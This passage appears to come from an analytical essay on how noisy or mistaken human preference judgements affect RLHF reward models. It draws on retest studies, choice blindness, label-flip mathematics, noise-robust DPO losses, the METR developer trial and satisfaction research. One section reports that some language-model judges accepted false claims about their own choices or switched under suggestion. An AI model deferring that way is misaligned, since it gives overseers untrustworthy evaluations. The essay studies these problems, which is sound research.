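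To interpret the contradictions, Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 PRISM cases in which one person had scored exactly the same answer from the same system more than once. They concluded that in 25 cases (57%) the person had no real preference, usually because a greeting or a thank-you gave them nothing to prefer. They attributed 14 cases to preferences constructed on the spot, four to confusion or careless reading, and one to a real but unsettled view.

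However, the researchers selected these 44 cases because the scores already differed by at least 15 points. The 57% is therefore a share of large contradictions only, and they acknowledge that it doesn't measure how often people lack a preference in general. The result also depends partly on their method, since they counted a large difference in scores on a greeting as a missing preference because they couldn't think of a preference that would explain it.

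Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent evaluators reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests. They split the evaluators at the median for consistency, so this meant removing half of them. They then simulated verdicts by drawing five people at a time and taking a majority vote on whether the request scored above 50. According to the appendix, 17 of the 150 verdicts (11%) changed when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did. The 18.6% figure may come from adding the two counts, which gives 28, or 18.7%.

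Their measure of consistency has a more serious problem. They took the variation in a person's scores within a theme, such as child harm, and divided it by the variation in random sets of that person's scores. But the requests in PluriHarms range from harmless to severe by design. Someone who gives nearly everything about child harm a score close to 100 will look consistent, while someone who separates mild requests from severe ones will look inconsistent.

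This could explain why the more consistent half of evaluators gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this difference as evidence that inconsistency makes verdicts too permissive. They leave open whether removing inconsistent evaluators would improve a reward model.

### Asking the same person again

Showing someone the same results twice, some time apart, is a cleaner way to measure reliability. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether chatbots should use what they remember about a user, includes a small test of this kind. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

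When raters compared the same answers twice, they preferred the same one both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). If they had first called an answer "much better", they chose it again in 34 of 46 cases (74%). If they had called it "slightly better", they chose it again in only 17 of 29 (59%). The researchers then used only the strong preferences to test their reward model.

With so few people, the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. Someone who moved from a slight preference to "about the same" also seems to count as disagreeing, so not everyone in the other 32% reversed their choice. Still, these people were judging answers to their own questions, which should be easier than guessing what a stranger wanted.

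A simple model turns agreement into an error rate. Suppose a person has a fixed preference, and each report independently names the wrong answer with probability e. Two reports agree if both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 - e)^2 + e^2

Agreement of 68% then corresponds to e = 0.2, or one wrong report in five. For strong preferences, e is about 0.15, and for slight ones it is about 0.29.

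People can be much more consistent in other tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to rate how similar two chatbot answers were, from 1 to 5. They showed some pairs again after a delay, with the answers in reverse order. The second rating matched the first in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 of 24 for form and 19 of 24 for meaning, and never differed by more than one point.

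Similarity is probably easier to judge than satisfaction, since the evaluator doesn't have to weigh an answer's strengths against its faults. Still, the study shows that a person's ratings of AI outputs can be stable even when other people disagree with them. Ratings of meaning were the most repeatable, but different people agreed on them least. *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* reports a similar result for picture labelling. That 2022 study retested six people after five months, and their scores correlated 0.79 with their own earlier scores, compared with 0.67 between different people.

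The gap may be smaller for chatbot answers. In *Aya Model* (2024), a second round of human judgements matched the first in 67% of comparisons, while in *TaP* (2025), agreement between people approached 80%. Two evaluators who shared the same preferences but each made random errors 20% of the time would agree in 68% of cases. Evaluators can therefore disagree even when they want the same things, but the tasks in these studies differ too much to show how often disagreement reflects different preferences.

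Developers could measure this inconsistency cheaply. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a project with 10,000 judgements would add $250 to a budget of $5,000. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), which presents a dataset of preferences about what robots should do, showed every participant the same 20 scenarios twice and gave more weight to people who repeated their choices.

Weighting evaluators by their consistency favours reliable judgements, whether or not they are valid. An evaluator who always picks the longer answer would pass every retest and receive a high weight. Two people would also both receive high weights if one consistently took "helpful" to mean informative and the other took it to mean emotionally supportive.

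### Choices that people do not recognise as their own

Besides retesting people's choices, researchers have tested whether people notice when someone switches their choice. In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between two faces, then secretly swapped the faces and presented the rejected one as the one they had picked. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, a failure psychologists call choice blindness, and they gave confident, detailed reasons for choices they had never made.

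Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted the experiment to RLHF. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. After half of the choices, participants saw a single answer on a new page, presented as the one they had selected, and were asked why it was better. Four times per person, it was actually the answer they had rejected.

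Participants pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people pointed out none of their four. One participant had chosen an explanation of how the planet Venus became associated with Lucifer. The page then showed the rejected answer instead, which claims that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it for "specific and accurate information".

The written reasons suggest that many people remembered more than they reported:

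| What the participant wrote after a swap | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed out the swap | 18 | 9% |
| Gave reasons that fit the answer they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fit the swapped answer | 42 | 21% |
| Gave reasons too vague to fit either | 71 | 35.5% |

In only about a fifth of the cases did people clearly defend an answer they had not chosen. In another third, they described the answer they had chosen, even though the page showed a different one. Some may have noticed the swap and assumed the website was faulty. Nine people who had reported nothing during the task described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards.

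The experiment suggests that people hold many of these preferences weakly, and that their explanations are poor evidence of why they chose as they did. This fits another of Wu's findings, that participants' choices matched the existing labels in HH-RLHF only 56% of the time, which is not much better than chance. But the 91% is not an error rate for preference data, because the software recorded each participant's original choice before the swap, and ordinary feedback platforms do not swap answers.

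The study is a small preprint by a single author, who used language models to code the explanations. Participants also couldn't see the other answer while giving their reasons. Professional platforms often show both, which would make a swap much easier to spot.

Replacing people with AI judges doesn't necessarily help. Wu told fifteen language models that they had chosen the answer they had rejected. Nine almost always corrected the mistake, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. One model, DeepSeek-R1, accepted the false claim 1.5% of the time when the conversation included its earlier reasoning and 51.7% of the time when that reasoning was removed. When Wu stated the model's choice correctly but said that the other answer was much better, the typical model switched 91% of the time. These were mostly cheaper or older models, so the rates may not apply to the judges that developers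 use now.

### What random flips do to a reward

Suppose that evaluators who made no errors would choose answer A over answer B with probability p, and that each report flips with probability e. A recorded choice of A is then either a correct report of A or a flipped report of B:

observed p = (1 - e)p + e(1 - p) = e + (1 - 2e)p

If p is 0.8 and e is 0.2, the observed probability is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.68. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the two reward scores is ln(p/(1 - p)). The fitted gap therefore falls from ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 to ln(0.68/0.32) = 0.75.

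With the same flip rate, close and clear preferences shrink by different amounts:

| True p | Observed p | True gap | Fitted gap | Share of gap left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 60% |
| 0.80 | 0.68 | 1.39 | 0.75 | 54% |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 2.94 | 1.21 | 41% |
| 0.99 | 0.794 | 4.60 | 1.35 | 29% |

Inconsistent judgements shrink the learned reward gap most when the preference is clear. If a fifth of reports flip, no answer can win more than 80% of its comparisons, so no fitted reward gap can exceed 1.39. An answer with a dangerous mistake may then score only slightly lower than one with a minor fault, even if error-free evaluators would see a huge difference. This matters in training because the system trades one quality against another according to the size of these gaps.

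The order of the two answers survives, however. Subtracting one half from both sides of the formula gives:

observed p - 1/2 = (1 - 2e)(p - 1/2)

As long as e is below 0.5, the right-hand side is positive exactly when p is above 0.5, so the better answer still wins most comparisons. At e = 0.5, both answers in every pair are equally likely to win, so the labels carry no information. If e is above 0.5, the order reverses and the worse answer wins most comparisons.

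Random flips also make labels less informative. If each label flips with probability e, the observed preference rate's distance from one half shrinks by a factor of 1 - 2e. For near-even pairs, the number of labels needed to detect the preference therefore grows by a factor of 1/(1 - 2e)^2, or about 2.8 when e = 0.2. At the usual 95% confidence level, telling a true 55% preference from an even split takes roughly 380 independent labels without flips and about 1,070 with flips at that rate.

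The same reasoning makes the inconsistent greeting scores less alarming. If people have no preference between two greetings and choose at random, each greeting wins half the time, and the reward model correctly learns that they are equally good, although the money spent on the labels was wasted. The reward model learns a false preference when people who have none choose in a consistent way, such as by picking the longer answer.

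Errors preserve the order of outputs only if they are about equally common for every pair. Suppose evaluators compare outputs A and B only with a third output, C. Without errors, A would beat C 80% of the time and B would beat it 70% of the time. If A is highly technical, its comparisons might have a flip rate of 0.35, while B's have a rate of 0.05. A then wins 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 59% of its comparisons, and B wins 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 68%. The reward model wrongly ranks B above A, even though both flip rates are well below one half. Reward models constantly rely on such indirect comparisons, because evaluators see only a tiny fraction of the possible pairs.

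### Whether large datasets average the errors out

Defenders of current practice can accept most of this and still argue that large datasets limit the harm. Ghafouri and colleagues discuss the view that inconsistencies are minor deviations that average out at scale, and that existing methods work well enough. Some averaging happens even with only one label per pair, because the reward model learns from many similar pairs. If errors are independent, this argument is largely right, and developers can compensate for the inconsistencies by collecting more labels.

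The reply fails when evaluators make the same errors. Let s be the typical size of one report's error, so that its variance is s^2, and let c be the correlation between the errors in any two reports. The sum of n errors has variance ns^2 + n(n - 1)cs^2, because each error varies by itself and each pair of errors also varies together. Dividing by n^2 gives the variance of the mean:

variance of the mean = s^2(c + (1 - c)/n)

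When c is zero, this is s^2/n, which falls towards zero as n grows. Otherwise, it never falls below cs^2. In the earlier example of the confident answer, averaging 100 independent reports cut the typical random error from 1.5 points to 0.15. If the errors had a correlation of 0.1, the average would typically be off by about 0.50 points with 100 reports and 0.47 with 10,000. However many reports the developer collected, their average would be no more accurate than that of ten independent reports.

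PluriHarms contains examples of both kinds of error. Two of its requests are for help finding weaknesses in an app, one on behalf of a security researcher and the other from someone studying the subject. The two scores differed by more than 30 points for 22% of evaluators, but these differences almost cancelled out in the averages, which were 48.2 and 49.3.

For the two reactor requests, a similar share of evaluators (24%) gave scores more than 30 points apart, and the averages across 91 people were 79.6 and 64.7. The wording pushed people in the same direction, so averaging their scores did not remove the 15-point gap. If the requests really are equivalent, adding evaluators would only measure that error more precisely.

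We can't tell from the share of people who contradict themselves whether averaging will work, because that share was nearly the same for both pairs. This is true even if the evaluators were right to score the requests differently because overriding controls while ignoring alarms sounds more reckless than maximising power.

Evaluators also share instructions, an interface and many reading habits, which could make their errors correlate. Nobody has a good general estimate of c for preference data, and it probably varies with the task. Training can amplify a shared error by favouring answers that exploit it.

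### Training on labels that are known to be wrong

Wu's other main experiment tests how label errors affect actual reward models. HH-RLHF has 160,800 pairs of answers for training, each labelled with the answer an evaluator preferred. Wu reversed a randomly chosen share of these labels, trained reward models on the result and tested them on 8,552 other pairs with their original labels. One model had 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and the other had 2 billion.

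The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved when 16.3% of labels were wrong for the small model and 32.6% for the larger one. Pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred answer scores higher, changed much less. It fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, 2.5 points with 20%, and 4.5 points with 30%.

The formula for random flips predicts roughly this result. Flips shrink the gaps between rewards but mostly preserve their order, and accuracy depends only on order. A developer who monitors accuracy alone could therefore miss a large loss in the reward signal. Errors in the test labels make accuracy even harder to interpret. If a fifth of the labels are wrong, a reward model that always identifies the better answer will appear to be only 80% accurate.

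With 10% of labels reversed, the small reward model ranked about 11% of test pairs differently from the one trained on the original labels. Some of these changes corrected errors and others introduced them, so most cancelled out in the accuracy figure. Training twice on the same labels would probably change some rankings too.

The correlation between the scores and answer length also rose, from 0.16 to 0.29 when 30% of the labels were reversed. Wu reversed labels at random, regardless of length, so random error in the reports can become systematic error in the reward model, which relies more on simple features when better evidence is scarce.

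To test whether this affects results, Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 requests and had the reward models pick the best. The model trained on the original labels then scored the picks. As more labels were reversed, the picks improved less on a random answer, and at 50%, where the labels are pure noise, they did not improve at all. But the corrupted reward models kept giving their own picks higher scores as they had more answers to choose from, so a developer who looked only at those scores would think the selection was working.

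Wu also concentrated the errors in particular pairs. Reversing the 30% of labels with the clearest preferences left the signal largely intact, while reversing the 30% with the slightest preferences nearly destroyed it. In the small model, errors on slight preferences changed the ranking of 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% for errors on clear ones. This is worrying because people are least consistent about slight preferences, as the three-day retest showed.

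The experiment exaggerates the danger, however, because Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, whereas evaluators who can barely tell two answers apart would mislabel about half the pairs. A reward model learns the wrong preference from labels that are always reversed, but learns nothing from random ones. The result is also somewhat surprising, since the standard training formula adjusts the model most when a label contradicts a large gap in scores. Wu suggests that the reward model learns disproportionately from close pairs, but the finding needs repeating on other data and with larger models.

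### Training losses that correct for noise

If developers know how often labels flip, they can build this into training. Most work on the idea uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly the model fits the labels. Let L(A, B) be the loss when the label says that A is better, and L(B, A) the loss when it says the opposite. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) replaces the ordinary loss for a label that favours A with this one:

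corrected loss = ((1 - e)L(A, B) - eL(B, A))/(1 - 2e)

With e = 0.2, the corrected loss is 1.33 times the loss for the recorded label minus 0.33 times the loss for the opposite label. Suppose A is the correct label. With probability 1 - e, the evaluator reports A and training uses the loss above. With probability e, the evaluator reports B and training uses the same formula with A and B exchanged. Averaging the two cases cancels the L(B, A) terms and leaves exactly L(A, B), so on average the model learns as if every label were correct.

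The correction removes the bias but not the noise. It multiplies each loss by more than one and subtracts another noisy term, so individual labels shift the learned reward further in either direction. As e approaches one half, the divisor approaches zero and the method stops working.

It also assumes that the developer knows the flip rate, e. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide, suggests that values from 0.05 to 0.2 cover most human labelling. The memory study's retest implies a rate at the top of that range, and a higher one for slight preferences. A wrong guess can make the estimate worse than no correction would. In the earlier example, the flip rate was 0.2, the true gap was 1.39 and the uncorrected gap was 0.75. A developer who assumed a flip rate of 0.1 would get 0.97, which is still an improvement. One who assumed 0.3 would get 2.94, more than twice the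 true gap.

Correcting for flipped labels recovers only part of the lost performance, even when the correction uses the true flip rate. In a test reported in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), researchers flipped labels at random and compared the resulting models with one trained on the original labels. A score of 50 means the two were equally good. Ordinary DPO scored 45.9 with 10% of labels flipped and 34.5 with 30%. Averaged over the flip rates, ordinary DPO scored 40.7 and the corrected loss, using the true rate, scored 45.3. Label smoothing also used the true rate but scored 36.8, worse than no correction. The researchers used a reward model to compare the answers, so these scores may not match what users would prefer.

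Newer methods drop the assumption that all labels are equally likely to be wrong. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a separate flip probability for each pair. A pair with a probability of 0.5 has no influence on training, and above 0.5 the method can treat the label as reversed. The reliability-weighted method also reduces the influence of doubtful labels, and in the same test it did better at every flip rate than ordinary DPO trained on the original labels.

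These methods decide which labels look wrong partly from what the model has already learned. A label that contradicts the general pattern may be a slip, or it may come from the only evaluator who noticed a subtle mistake. If most evaluators prefer a confident but false answer, the labels from the minority who chose the accurate one will look like noise. Retesting the evaluators would not reveal the problem, because the majority would probably make the same choice again.

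## When people are satisfied with poor results

Retesting evaluators can show whether they are consistent, but checking whether they are right requires a measure of the result that doesn't depend on anyone's satisfaction. Such measures are rare for the kind of work that chatbots do, so some of the best evidence comes from studies in lecture halls and hospitals. In one careful study of AI tools, though, researchers compared how much time experienced programmers thought the tools had saved them with how long the work had taken.

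### Programmers who thought they had saved time

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and improve. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour to take part.

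Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with AI tools and without them. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and two Claude models that were among the best available in early 2025. They completed 246 tasks, 136 of them with AI allowed, and recorded how long each one took. The researchers then estimated the effect of AI:

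change in time = (average time with AI allowed)/(average time without AI) - 1

A negative result means AI saved time. The table also shows what each estimate would mean for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Estimate | Change in time | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | -39% | 61 |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | -38% | 62 |
| Developers' forecast before the work | -24% | 76 |
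| Developers' estimate after the study | -20% | 80 |
| Measured effect | +19% | 119 |

The developers did about 15 tasks each, but this changed their average estimate by only four percentage points. The measured effect is uncertain, and METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39% more time. Even if the true figure was 2%, the developers were wrong by 22 points.

The developers were much better at predicting how long the same tasks would take. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 when AI was allowed and 0.59 when it wasn't. The developers also reported the actual times themselves, so the trial doesn't show that people can't tell how long they have been working. They misjudged how the time they had spent compared with the time they would have spent without AI, which nobody had observed.

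Screen recordings show that when developers were allowed to use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing requests, waiting for the AI and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Some said the work took less effort, so they may have mistaken easier work for faster work, although the trial did not test this explanation. Developers who like easier work may have good reason to be satisfied with the tool, even though they misjudged how long the work took.

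The sample is small, and the developers knew when they were using AI. Some said the experiment had led them to use it more than they normally would, but they slowed down about as much as the others. The tasks where AI was allowed also happened to be slightly harder. The raw difference in average times was 34%, and the 19% estimate comes from a regression that uses the developers' forecasts to adjust for difficulty.

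Becker and colleagues warn against generalising the slowdown to other programmers, because the developers they studied knew their projects so well that an AI assistant had little to add. METR thought the mistaken estimates were the more robust finding. In a note on how it communicates its research, METR (2025) preferred the summary "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" to "AI slows down developers".

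### What METR's later studies changed

AI tools improved quickly, so METR began a second trial in August 2025, covering 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they don't trust its results. By then, many developers did not want to do half of their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour. Some developers declined to take part, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The trial therefore probably missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most.

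METR estimates that AI reduced the time by 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first trial, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, it estimates a 4% reduction, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more now than it did in early 2025, but calls these data very weak evidence of how much more.

If the 18% is right, the returning developers' old belief that AI saved them about 20% of their time would have become almost exactly true because the tools improved, even if their judgement didn't. The follow-up therefore weakens the claim that AI slows developers down, but not the finding that they misjudged its effect in 2025.

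Some people refuse to work without AI, so a newer study design gives it to everyone. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants using a newer model achieved in about 4.4 hours what users of an older model achieved in eight. That is a large measured gain, but it doesn't show how much time either model saves compared with no AI.

People's estimates of how much AI speeds up their work are now far higher than those in the first trial. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, which means spending 67% less time on the same tasks. Respondents' median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR's staff, who were familiar with the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of value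 of any group.

Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold increase on two or more measures of value. METR looked at the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. It can't say how far off the typical answer is, because it knows of only one study, the 2025 trial, that compared beliefs with measurements for the same people and the same quantity.

In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into their answers. On one index of benchmarks, the company's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate. The two figures measure different things, since an individual can work much faster without the whole company speeding up as much.

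### Learning and the feeling of learning

Students can also misjudge what has helped them learn. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (2019), Louis Deslauriers and colleagues randomly split 149 physics students at Harvard into two groups. One group listened to an experienced lecturer explain the material and solve problems on the board. The other students tried the same problems in small groups before the instructor explained the solutions. The two groups swapped methods for a second class on a different topic. After each class, the students took a test and reported how much they felt they had learned.

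Students in the active class scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test than students in the lecture, but rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. A system that learns from comparisons might compare one randomly chosen student from each class. If both measures follow a bell curve, the lecture student would report more learning in about 65% of these comparisons, while the student from the active class would have the higher test score in about 63%.

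Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model trained on the students' reports would score the lecture 0.62 higher than the active class, since ln(0.65/0.35) is about 0.62. A reward model trained on the test results would score the lecture 0.53 lower. Reports from more students would make the first estimate more precise, but the ranking would still be wrong.

Deslauriers and colleagues suggest that a fluent lecture makes the material feel easy, while struggling with a problem feels like failing to learn. Beginners also know too little to notice what they have misunderstood. The main confounder is that students had spent most of the term in more conventional lectures, so some of the low ratings may reflect discomfort with a new method. Students also took the test straight after the class, so it didn't measure what they remembered months later.

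### Satisfied patients

The evidence from medicine is more divided, largely because researchers can't randomly assign patients to be satisfied. In *The Cost of Satisfaction* (2012), Joshua Fenton and colleagues used a national survey in which about 52,000 American adults rated their health care overall and their doctors on listening, explaining things, showing respect and giving them enough time.

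The most satisfied quarter of patients had 12% higher odds of a hospital admission in the following year than the least satisfied quarter, and their care cost about 9% more. Among the roughly 36,000 people whose survival the researchers could track, the death rate was 26% higher in the most satisfied quarter (95% confidence interval 5% to 53%). The researchers adjusted these figures for age, income, recorded illnesses and other factors. Fenton and colleagues suggest that doctors may please patients by agreeing to unnecessary tests and treatments.

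Illness is the main confounder. Seriously ill people see their doctors more often and may feel closer to them and more grateful, and they are also more likely to die. The association between satisfaction and death didn't weaken when the researchers left out patients in the poorest health, which counts against a simple version of this explanation. Still, a survey can't record everything that makes one person frailer than another.

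Comparisons between hospitals, by contrast, tend to link patient satisfaction with better care. A 2010 study by Seth Glickman and colleagues covered about 6,500 heart attack patients at 25 American hospitals. Hospitals with more satisfied patients followed treatment guidelines more closely and had lower death rates, even after the researchers adjusted for how closely each hospital followed the guidelines. A 2013 review by Cathal Doyle and colleagues, covering 55 studies, also found that good patient experience usually went with safer and more effective care. But having plenty of nurses may both please a hospital's patients and keep more of them alive, so these studies don't show that patients can recognize good treatment.

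In a smaller 2006 study, John Chang and colleagues compared 236 older patients' ratings of their care with a detailed check of whether they had received the recommended treatment. Patients gave higher ratings when their doctors communicated well, but the ratings had no clear relationship with the technical quality of the care. Few patients know which test a doctor should have ordered, so they may be rating how well the doctor listened. If these results are typical, satisfaction will reflect medical quality only where good communication and good treatment occur together, which may be true of hospitals more often than of individual doctors.

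### Psychiatrists who disagree about chatbot answers

If patients can't judge technical quality, one solution is to ask experts. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot answers to invented messages about mental health problems. After practising with the scales together for 90 minutes, the psychiatrists rated every answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including correctness, empathy and how clearly the chatbot stated its limits. They didn't know which of four models had written each answer.

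The raters agreed poorly, as measured by the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the answers instead of from the raters. It is 1 when raters always agree, and researchers usually consider anything below 0.40 poor. For a single rater, the correlation ranged from 0.087 for stating limits to 0.295 for active listening. Pooling all eight qualities gave 0.27 for one rater and 0.53 for the average of three.

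A second statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It ranged from 0.209 for active listening to -0.203 for stating limits. Jafari and colleagues interpret the negative value as a sign that when one rater scored high, others scored low. But alpha can also be negative when one rater is consistently stricter than another. If one rater gives three answers 4, 4 and 5, and another gives them 2, 2 and 3, alpha is -0.36, even though both rank the answers identically.

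Much of the disagreement came from how strict the psychiatrists were. One gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 for stating the chatbot's limits, while another gave a mix of 3s, 4s and 5s. In interviews, the strict psychiatrist said they gave high scores only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. The lenient one was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

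Asking the psychiatrists to choose between pairs of answers would correct for some being consistently stricter than others, but one who gives nearly every answer a 2 would have few preferences to report.

Jafari and colleagues say that the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, but their table shows slightly more disagreement about answers that might reinforce hallucinations. Scores for those answers were an average of 0.602 points from the mean rating, compared with 0.598 for suicidal thoughts and a low of 0.461 for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The psychiatrists disagreed a good deal on every topic, and only somewhat more on the most dangerous cases.

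Disagreement like this reveals errors only if the question has a right answer. When two experts give different answers to such a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, so their average error rate is at least half the rate at which they disagree. If they disagree in 30% of cases, they are wrong at least 15% of the time on average. Low disagreement doesn't guarantee a low error rate, because two experts who always agree may make the same mistakes.

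Two of the three psychiatrists judged whether the chatbot had stated its limits by different standards. One asked whether it had said it was an AI, and the other asked whether it had behaved appropriately for what it was, so they could have disagreed even if each applied their own standard perfectly. One of the three told the researchers, "There's no blood test for a good response", and the study has no record of what happened to patients to check the ratings against. Each psychiatrist also rated each answer only once, so the study can't show how much of the remaining disagreement came from psychiatrists who would have rated the same answer differently a second time.

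Averaging the scores for training could create a standard that none of the psychiatrists holds. This doesn't show that their satisfaction was mistaken.

### Long answers with many references

Some chatbot answers contain mistakes that anyone could check. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) studied whether evaluators noticed them. Three evaluators judged answers from four chatbots over three rounds, and two analysts then examined the answers and the judgements. The questions covered news events and everyday problems, and those in the last round were designed to mislead.

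Evaluators tended to be more satisfied with dense answers and long lists of references, whether or not the references were credible. They also valued details nobody had asked for. One question was about changes to a UNESCO charter on AI education. Google's chatbot Gemini correctly identified the charter as nonexistent but listed changes to it anyway, and none of the evaluators objected.

The three evaluators were academics from the research team who knew the purpose of the study, so they should have been unusually alert. But three people from one team can't show how common the problem is, and the paper doesn't estimate its size. The evaluators also sometimes marked down accurate answers with good references. Developers had already trained these chatbots partly to win approval, which may have made the mistakes harder to spot.

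The main confounder is that long answers are sometimes better, and the researchers didn't vary length while keeping the content the same. Mark Steyvers and colleagues ran a more controlled test in *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025). People were more confident in an AI system's answers when the explanations were longer, even though the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. Together, the two studies make it likely that length by itself raises satisfaction, at least when people can't easily check the answer.

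### When satisfaction tracks results

An eye test is a good example of a case where people's satisfaction matches the results. The optometrist switches between two lenses and asks which makes the letters clearer. The answers help determine the prescription, which the optometrist can check by asking the patient to read smaller letters. Patients don't need to know any optics, because they came for clear vision and can see the result immediately. They also compare the lenses using the same letters, seconds apart.

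The METR developers never saw the same task done both with and without AI. More experience with the tools would not necessarily have corrected their time estimates, since finishing a task with AI doesn't show how long it would have taken without it. They seem to have judged the finished code better, because they could inspect it and apply their expertise. They submitted their work when they were satisfied with it, usually for another developer to review, and they spent about as long on corrections after the review whether or not they had used AI.

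Experts also need to find out when they are wrong. In 2009, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued that people develop reliable intuitions only where there are regular patterns to learn and they get enough practice with prompt feedback. Weather forecasters have both, and in 1977 Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler reported that when American forecasters gave a certain chance of rain, it rained on about that share of occasions. A psychiatrist who rates a chatbot's answer never finds out what the reader did next. As one of the three pointed out, telling someone that they are fine may feel supportive now but delay their treatment for years. Learning the outcome can also change how people rate advice on ordinary purchases. In a simulated marketplace, people's ratings of an AI adviser changed once they learned what they had bought.

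Even a capable evaluator can miss a mistake for lack of time. If an answer cites ten sources and each takes three minutes to check, a careful judgement takes half an hour, while forming an impression of the answer takes perhaps one minute. In the study by Oliveira and colleagues, both the evaluators and the analysts reported an overwhelming mental load. Under such conditions, people are likely to judge an answer by its number of references because counting them is quick.

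People are tempted to rely on fluency for the same reason, and a clear explanation is some evidence of a correct one, because someone who understands a subject can often explain it clearly. Fluency misled the physics students because they learned less from the smoother class. Trying to solve a new problem alone before rating the lecture would have given them better evidence of what they had learned than how easy the lecture felt.

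People can judge even hidden qualities fairly well if those qualities are linked to something visible. In 2012, Felix Greaves and colleagues compared about 10,000 online ratings of English hospitals with official records. Hospitals that patients rated as cleaner had lower rates of MRSA, a dangerous infection that patients can't see, although the relationship was modest. This relationship depends on hospitals cleaning for hygiene. A hospital that moved its cleaners from the operating theatres to the entrance hall could improve its ratings while infections rose.

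## What training on satisfaction selects for

Errors in satisfaction ratings matter more when the ratings are used to train a system, because training makes highly rated results more common. Some results are rated highly because the evaluator overestimated them, so the system can learn whatever makes people overestimate a result along with the qualities they want. How much harm this does depends largely on the kind of error.

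### The best-rated of 100 answers

A simple way to use ratings is to produce many answers and keep the highest-rated one, as Wu did when using reward models to pick the best of 64. Suppose a system writes 100 answers whose utility follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The evaluator's error follows the same distribution but is independent of utility, and each rating is the sum of the two.

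A survey of these answers would be fairly accurate. The errors would mostly cancel out, so the average rating would typically be about 0.1 away from the average utility. But the highest-rated answer probably came first partly because the evaluator happened to overrate it.

On average, the highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.51. The ratings have a standard deviation of √2, because they combine two sources of variation, so the best rating averages √2 × 2.51 = 3.55. This formula gives the part of a rating that is utility:

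expected utility = rating × (variance of utility)/(variance of utility + variance of error)

Utility and error each have a variance of 1, so utility accounts for half of the variance in ratings. The chosen answer has an expected utility of 1.77, and its rating overstates that utility by 1.77 on average. A perfect judge would have picked an answer with an expected utility of 2.51.

| Answers to choose from | Rating of the chosen answer | Its utility | Utility with a perfect judge |
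|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

The noisy judge needs about 3,000 answers to do as well as a perfect judge does with 100. The winning rating also exaggerates utility more as the number of answers grows, so a developer who trusts it will become increasingly overconfident. But the utility of the chosen answer keeps rising, so independent errors of this kind slow improvement without reversing it. The developer can correct the exaggeration by asking a new evaluator to rate the winner, as long as they don't make the same mistake.

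### Rare but large errors

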